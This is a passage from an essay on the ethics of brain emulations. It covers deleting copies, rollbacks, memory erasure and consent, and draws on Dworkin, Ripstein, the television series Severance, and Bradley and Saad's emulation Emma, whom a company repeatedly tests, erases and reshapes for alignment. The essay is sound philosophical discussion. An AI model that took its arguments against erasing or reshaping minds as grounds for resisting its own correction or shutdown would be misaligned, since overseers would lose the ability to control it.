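But Aaronson is measuring what everyone else loses. Suppose an operator saves the copy at midnight, switches it off, and never runs the file again. Nobody has irreversibly destroyed anything, yet the copy never phones Sam. If the copy was a separate person, it has lost the same fifty years it would have lost had the operator deleted the file. A backup can protect an em from that loss only if somebody eventually runs it.

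Aaronson imagines a climber who makes backup copies of himself before a dangerous trip, returns unharmed and finds the copies an expensive nuisance. He asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither, and leaves the question open. A copy that has never run has no experiences of its own to lose, but it has as much of a possible future as the climber does.

### Deletion that leaves nothing behind

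Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, are much more concerned about deletion. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tempts her to act against humanity, and when she chooses badly it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also rolls her back to the states in which she works best, which for many office tasks means believing she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a pleasant holiday. For harder problems, the company develops copies that exist just long enough to solve one part and report the answer.

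Bradley and Saad take these practices from earlier work. They cite Bostrom's work from 2014 and a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman for rolling an em back to a productive state, and Hanson, among others, for the short-lived copies. They define emulations with reference to a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom.

Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive having memories erased, and perhaps even splitting in two or fusing with someone else. But the company routinely deletes copies of Emma, "leaving no remnant of the past person". Most people think that destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is an excuse such as self-defence. The company can't claim self-defence, because the early Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone and the company created whatever danger the later ones pose. Bradley and Saad add that if death is bad because of what it takes away, it could be much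 worse for Emma than for a human, since she might otherwise have lived indefinitely. The figure of 91,000 units would then be far too low.

This argument is strongest for the early Emmas, whose minds differed so much from the finished version that little of them may be left in it. It is weaker for a spur, because when the operator ends an hour-old copy, the original still has every memory, friendship and plan the copy had when it was made. Bradley and Saad could reply that the original is another person who resembles the copy. But then it would be hard to treat a rollback as an erasure that Emma survives, since a rollback can consist of exactly the same steps as ending a spur. A rollback does not fit neatly on either side of their distinction, because it has the effect of a memory erasure but the method of a deletion.

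They also doubt that backups would solve the company's problem. Saving Emma at important moments would at best reduce the risk of wrongful destruction, and it would add to the number of beings that the company arguably should not have created. Somebody would have to decide how often to save her and guarantee that nobody deleted the files. Saving her every hour would limit each loss to an hour, but after a year there would be more than 8,700 Emmas in storage, each with a claim to be run.

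If copies are separate people, one copy's good fortune can't make up for another's loss. Bradley and Saad observe that a thief can't make up for stealing from you by giving a generous present to a stranger. The trunk em's holidays would then not benefit the copies that worked and ended, although each of them remembers enjoying such holidays.

### Short lives in large numbers

A company that ran the holiday scheme would end a thousand copies a day. If each of those endings is a death, the company would be responsible for 365,000 deaths a year.

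A critic who prefers fewer lives with more time and choice in them can object to a future of short-lived copies without settling the puzzles about identity. A defender can answer that the copies end without pain or fear, and that if an hour of absorbing work is good for the one who does it, more such hours are better. But if Nagel was right that a loss can harm someone who never notices it, the absence of fear does little to show that the copies aren't harmed.

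The defense also depends on the hour being worth having. Alexander fears that employers would adjust and drug ems until they thought only about the task in front of them, and he is unsure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious. Hanson replies that Alexander values leisure too much, and that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. He adds that breaks, wandering thoughts and office friendships help people work well, so the most productive ems would probably keep them.

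If Alexander is right about those ems, the spur's hour may be worth nothing to it, and the spur may not be someone who can lose a future. If Hanson is right, the hour is valuable in itself, but the copy's later hours would be valuable too. Stronger evidence from a defender that a spur enjoys its work is therefore also evidence that the spur loses more when the operator ends it.

Employers could retire their spurs instead. Alexander explains how an em could live on very small savings by running slowly. If a year at normal speed costs $100, a year at a thousandth of that speed costs ten cents, which is the interest on $10 at 1 per cent. A spur with $10 in the bank could carry on indefinitely, living through one week about every twenty years. But an hour at normal speed costs only about a cent, so the employer would have to set aside nearly nine hundred times as much for the spur's retirement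 as it spent on the spur's hour of work.

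## Who can agree to an erasure, and can it wrong someone it does not harm?

A host admits only guests who sign a form agreeing to have their memory of the evening erased. One guest signs at eight without much thought. By midnight the guest has met Sam, learned half a song and decided to keep the memory, and asks the host not to erase it. The host erases it anyway. The next morning the guest feels fine and has no complaints.

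The guest agreed before the party, refused during it and was content afterwards. Doctors and lawyers have argued for decades about which of a person's conflicting wishes should count, because some people who fear dementia write *advance directives*, instructions for their care once they can no longer decide for themselves.

### Margo's directive

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik met Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no apparent order. He thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, explains how the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her as a test case. Suppose Margo had signed a directive years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and she now needs such treatment. Should her doctors let her die?

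Dworkin thought that respect for Margo required following the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) argues that we let people make bad decisions because autonomy lets them shape a whole life around their own values. He rejects the explanation that people usually know their own interests best, because we also let them do things they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape their life in this way, so in his view the last decision they made while they were able to remains in force.

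The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she points out that people tend to overestimate how much illness and injury will lower their well-being, and that many patients forget the values behind their directives. She would limit the power of a directive over patients who can still enjoy their lives. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, questions whether such patients have lost their autonomy. A woman with moderate Alzheimer's may be too confused to act on her belief that helping others is good, but she still holds it, and other people can help her act on it. Carter also thinks Margo's present preferences can be authentically hers and can overrule the directive.

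All four argue about someone who can't manage her own affairs. The guest at midnight can, so the case for obeying the form signed at eight is much weaker than the case for obeying Margo's directive.

### Changing one's mind at midnight

Another of Dworkin's examples is closer to the party. A Jehovah's Witness, whose faith forbids blood transfusions, signs a document telling doctors not to give him one even if he asks for it. When the time comes, he wants to live and pleads for blood. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled tomorrow, because he is still in charge of his life and has made a new decision. But if the accident that made him need blood also left him temporarily deranged, Dworkin thinks his plea doesn't cancel the document and a transfusion would violate his autonomy.

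By this reasoning, a sober guest can withdraw at midnight. The host can't reply that the guest will be content in the morning, because the Witness's feelings tomorrow didn't settle his case either. Dworkin compares the Witness to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. The sailors were right to ignore his shouting because the song had taken away his judgement, but a party rarely does that to a sober guest.

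The guest also knows more at midnight than at eight. Dresser's point about poor predictions applies here, since the guest signed the form on the doorstep without knowing they would meet Sam. The excitement of the evening might make the guest overrate the memory, but people are free to make many other decisions while excited.

The guest's right to withdraw doesn't depend on any theory of identity. If the same person signs at eight and refuses at midnight, the later decision replaces the earlier one. If they are different people, as a spur and its original might be, the one who signed had no authority over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* notes that letting one person take over another's affairs would clearly violate the second person's rights. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock make an exception for a successor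 who is no longer a person, over whom the earlier self has "something like a property right". A spur that is dancing and making plans for tomorrow is still a person, so the exception doesn't apply.

A very drunk guest is more like the deranged Witness, so on Dworkin's view the form signed at eight would stand. But according to the encyclopedia, Shiffrin thinks a person's ability to control their experiences by making choices deserves protection even without much reflection behind it, so a slurred "no" might still count. The host can often avoid the problem by waiting. For a selective edit, the host can leave the record alone until noon and ask again. Delaying a rollback until noon would make the em lose another twelve hours, so an operator who plans one should keep the em sober enough to answer at midnight.

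The other guests may also have a complaint. Suppose they told secrets all evening because everyone had agreed to forget them. A guest who backs out at midnight breaks a promise to them, and may owe them silence or even money. But that doesn't entitle the host to alter the guest's mind by force. Similarly, a man who has agreed to donate a kidney can still back out on the morning of the operation, however badly he lets the patient down.

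### Deleting the objection

In *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, Vogelstein gives a reason to think it matters that nobody still holds the objection by morning. In Vogelstein's example, Jim orders a car in blue, a colour that stands for everything he thinks good and holy. The next day, an illness destroys his colour vision and all his concepts and memories of colour. The dealer rings his wife, Anne, to confirm the paint. Vogelstein thinks Anne would not violate Jim's autonomy by choosing another colour, because respecting someone's autonomy means honouring the wishes they have now, and Jim no longer has any wish that a blue car would satisfy.

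Suppose the host kept a copy of the deleted record. On Vogelstein's view, the guest's plea last night doesn't oblige the host to restore the record today, because the host can ask the guest what they want now. But the plea was a present wish when the host overrode it at midnight, so by Vogelstein's principle the erasure was wrong, even if the guest no longer cares about it by morning.

The host also caused the guest's indifference, whereas nobody gave Jim his illness. If indifference caused by the wrongdoer were an excuse, people could do whatever they liked to each other as long as they erased the victim's objection afterwards. Bradley and Saad make a related point about Emma, the emulation whose company reshapes her mind. She might agree to the company's constant monitoring if asked, but they think her agreement would be worth little if the company had produced it by deceiving and brainwashing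 her.

A guest who learns what happened and doesn't mind has forgiven the host. That host is luckier than one whose guest is furious, but still acted without permission. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows a car without asking didn't have permission, even if the owner turns out not to mind.

### A nap in someone else's bed

Some erasures leave the person no worse off. Suppose an em spends a dull evening sorting files, worth 1 unit, and would never have thought about it again. That night an operator secretly deletes the memory. The em's life contains 1 unit from the evening either way, so the harm on the comparative account is 1 − 1 = 0.

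The philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that people can wrong each other without doing any harm. *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) criticizes John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. In Ripstein's best-known example, a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets, and leaves without a trace. You are no worse off and may never find out, but he has still wronged you, because it is up to you who uses your house. Ripstein prefers a principle Mill states a few sentences after the harm principle, that each person is sovereign over their own body and mind.

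Some courts have treated land in much the same way. In a case reprinted in the casebook chapter *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a man surveyed land he wrongly believed was his. The court held that surveying the land without marking trees differed only in degree from marking them, since "it is the entry that constitutes the trespass".

The operator who deletes the em's dull evening does the em no harm, but enters its mind without permission. If people have a say over who sleeps in their beds, they presumably have at least as much say over what happens in their minds. This may explain why deleting a memory can seem worse than failing to store one, even when both leave a person with the same total well-being.

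The philosopher David Sobel raises a problem for views on which people own themselves. If it is always seriously wrong to use what belongs to someone without permission, then it is seriously wrong to kick up dust that settles on a passer-by. Deleting an em's memory of waiting for a lift might be a similarly trivial infringement. Ripstein's defenders could accept that some infringements are trivial and still object to the operator, who acted on purpose and could easily have asked.

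Secrecy makes the operator's act worse, because the em has only the operator's word that the evening was dull. An operator who had spent the evening tormenting the em would have reason to delete the same four hours and give the same account. Dennett's anaesthetists, who gave scopolamine to patients they suspected of having been awake, may have benefited those patients by sparing them a terrible memory. But the drug also took away the patients' chance to complain, and the doctors had an interest in avoiding complaints.

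Strict consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, can still say that an erasure with no bad results wrongs nobody. But they would probably support the same rule against secret erasures, because the people who carry them out are badly placed to judge which ones are harmless.

### Eight thousand units nobody remembers

Agreeing to forget work is a separate case because somebody else usually benefits from the work. A guest who agrees to forget a party trades the memory for an evening they enjoy, but a worker who agrees to forget a day at the office may not enjoy the day at all.

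Alexander's trunk em spends every day on holiday while its thousand copies work. Suppose the work is mildly unpleasant, at one unit of discomfort an hour, and each copy does an eight-hour day:

**1,000 copies × 8 hours × 1 unit = 8,000 units of discomfort a day**

The trunk em remembers none of it. If its own day on the beach is worth 10 units, the arrangement produces 10 − 8,000 = −7,990 units a day. If a researcher asked the surviving em about its life every evening, it would describe only its days on the beach.

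The result depends heavily on what the work is like:

| The copies' day | Each copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Eight mildly unpleasant hours | −8 | −8,000 |
| Twenty-four such hours, as in *Book Review* | −24 | −24,000 |
| Eight mildly pleasant hours | +8 | +8,000 |
| Seven mildly pleasant hours and one at −10 | −3 | −3,000 |

The copies might also enjoy thinking about the beach. If that were worth 3 units to each of them, the loss in the first row would shrink to 5,000.

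These figures don't depend on whether the copies are the same person as the trunk em, because forgotten discomfort was just as bad while it lasted. Identity does affect who bears the discomfort. If the trunk em and its thousand copies are all one person, that person had a dreadful day but remembers a lovely one. If they are separate people, each copy had a mildly bad day and only the trunk em had a lovely one, at the beach.

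Pleasant work causes no discomfort, but it still requires consent. Similarly, the guest enjoyed the party, but the host had no right to override the guest's refusal.

### Who gets the wages?

An employer might offer less money for forgotten work because the worker "won't remember a thing". Suppose an ordinary worker's day causes 8 units of discomfort, and remembering it that evening would add 1 more. Erasing the memory reduces the total from 9 to 8. That could justify slightly lower pay, but not a token payment.

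In the television series *Severance*, employees of a company called Lumon have an operation that divides their memories in two, so that at work they remember nothing of their lives outside, and outside they remember nothing of their work. The characters call the two halves the "innie" and the "outie". The Prindle Institute (2022) sets out the liberal defence of the operation, that people should be free to make choices that affect only themselves. This defence depends on the innie and the outie being the same person.

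In "Severed Minds", an article in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, the philosopher Jeremy Davis argues that an innie and an outie are different people in one body because they share no memories, relationships or desires. Only the outie agreed to the operation, and the outie gets all the benefits of the innie's work. Some innies seem happy enough, but Davis replies that they have no control over their lives, no leisure and no chance of lasting relationships, so on some objective-list theories their lives are still going badly.

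Boing Boing's *Are We Torturing Our Sleeping Selves* (2025) asks the same question about dreams. If a stressful, well-paid job gives someone nightmares that they never remember, does the money compensate the dreamer? People may accept a loss in one part of their own lives for a gain in another, but they may not impose a loss on somebody else for their own gain. Unlike Davis, The Escapist denies that the operation in *Severance* creates a new person, because the law doesn't treat people with amnesia as new people. On that view, the person who did the work receives the wages.

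The worker who forgets a single day is better off than an innie in one respect. Throughout that day, the worker remembers having a family and rent to pay and knows the money will help, whereas an innie knows almost nothing about the life the wages pay for. A spur is somewhere between the two. It knows where the money is going and may be glad of it, but someone earning money for a twin might be too. The most reliable way to compensate a spur is to give it something it can enjoy while working.

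Forgetting also prevents workers from using one day's experience to decide whether to return the next. A worker who hated Monday but has forgotten it agrees to Tuesday knowing no more than before. Licon, in *To Thine Own Selves Be True*, compares the innie and outie to parties whose interests conflict, such as a client and a banker who makes decisions that enrich her and lose the client money. The outie has little incentive to find out what the work is like, since the answer might be upsetting. In the series, Helly's innie repeatedly tries to escape and attempts suicide, and her outie still refuses to let her leave. *Two Persons in One Man* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes another outie who turns down his innie's request to resign.

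An employer could solve part of this problem by letting workers leave themselves a message before each erasure. Workers could learn most of what they needed to know from even one word, "stay" or "quit". If an employer forbade such messages, workers would have good reason to suspect that theirs would be "quit".

Licon doesn't think dividing a mind this way is always wrong. He imagines a security agent who has the operation so that nobody can force secrets out of them, and suggests that both halves might endorse it on reflection. He thinks it matters whether the arrangement treats the innie as someone with a stake in it or as a tool.

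### Choosing minds that say yes

If only Hanson's relaxed ems volunteer to be copied, an employer could say that every copy had agreed. Alexander worries that when something horrifies 99 per cent of people, an em society could ignore them and copy the 1 per cent who are happy to do it.

Selecting willing people doesn't make their consent invalid. Most people would refuse to spend a winter in Antarctica, but those who agree to go have still consented. Bradley and Saad object to Emma's treatment partly because nobody could have obtained her consent to the process that made her willing. That objection doesn't apply to Hanson's volunteers, who were willing before the employer found them.

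Bradley and Saad also discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft imagined by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza. Its designers give it an overwhelming desire to dive into the sun for science, and it does so joyfully. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission were trivial, the probe would lack self-respect and its designers would have acted wrongly in making it that way. Something similar could be true of an em that was happy to end for an hour's filing. The employer didn't give the em that attitude, but copied the em a thousand times because the attitude was convenient.

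An em's consent is valid only if it understands what it is agreeing to and can refuse without ruin. The trunk em understands poorly, since it remembers no working day. It may also be unable to refuse safely, because Alexander expects the economy to leave behind ems who won't take part. If an em that refuses can't earn enough to rent the computer it runs on, it may agree more out of fear than because it is relaxed about endings.

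A copy must also be able to change its mind, as the guest can at midnight. It starts out remembering that it agreed, but may feel differently eight hours later. Suppose an employer asks each of the thousand copies at the end of each day, and five want to carry on. After a year there would be 1,825 of them, and running them at normal speed would cost $182,500 a year, at $100 each. An employer who had budgeted for this could reasonably claim to have the other copies' consent. Without asking, the employer would know only that the original was willing in the morning.

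We need more evidence of consent when more is at stake. Bradley and Saad point out that doctors need much better evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. A signature and a chance to withdraw are probably enough for a guest who will lose 3 units of recollection after a party they enjoyed. A copy that may be giving up decades of life for an employer's profit is more like the kidney donor, so its cheerful temperament is not enough evidence that it consents.

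### Promises, witnesses and culprits

A guest who freely agrees to an erasure can't agree to it on behalf of other people. If the guest tells Sam "I'll help you move on Saturday", knowing that the memory will be gone by morning, the guest misleads Sam by not mentioning it. A note on the fridge would fix this. A rollback is harder to fix, because the restored em may not be the one that made the promise. But the operator knows about it and should at least pass the message on.

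A note is less useful if the guest witnessed an assault. The victim may need a witness who can answer questions, including ones nobody thought to ask that night, so the form signed at eight can't settle whether the host may delete the memory. An operator could save the em's midnight state before a rollback and run it again at the trial. The witness would then wake up in court believing the party had just ended, and might object strongly to being switched off again after giving evidence.

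The guest who committed the assault can't escape blame by forgetting it. The Escapist observes that the law holds people responsible for what they did, whether or not they remember it, so someone who commits murder while on a memory drug should still face prosecution.

It is harder to say what a restored em deserves. If it planned the assault before eight and arranged the rollback as an alibi, it still has the plan in mind and has little ground to object to being arrested. If the quarrel broke out at ten, the restored em never formed the intention to hit anyone, and punishing it might be like punishing the culprit's twin. The operator should still tell it what happened, because it has the same temper it had at eight and may meet the same guest again.
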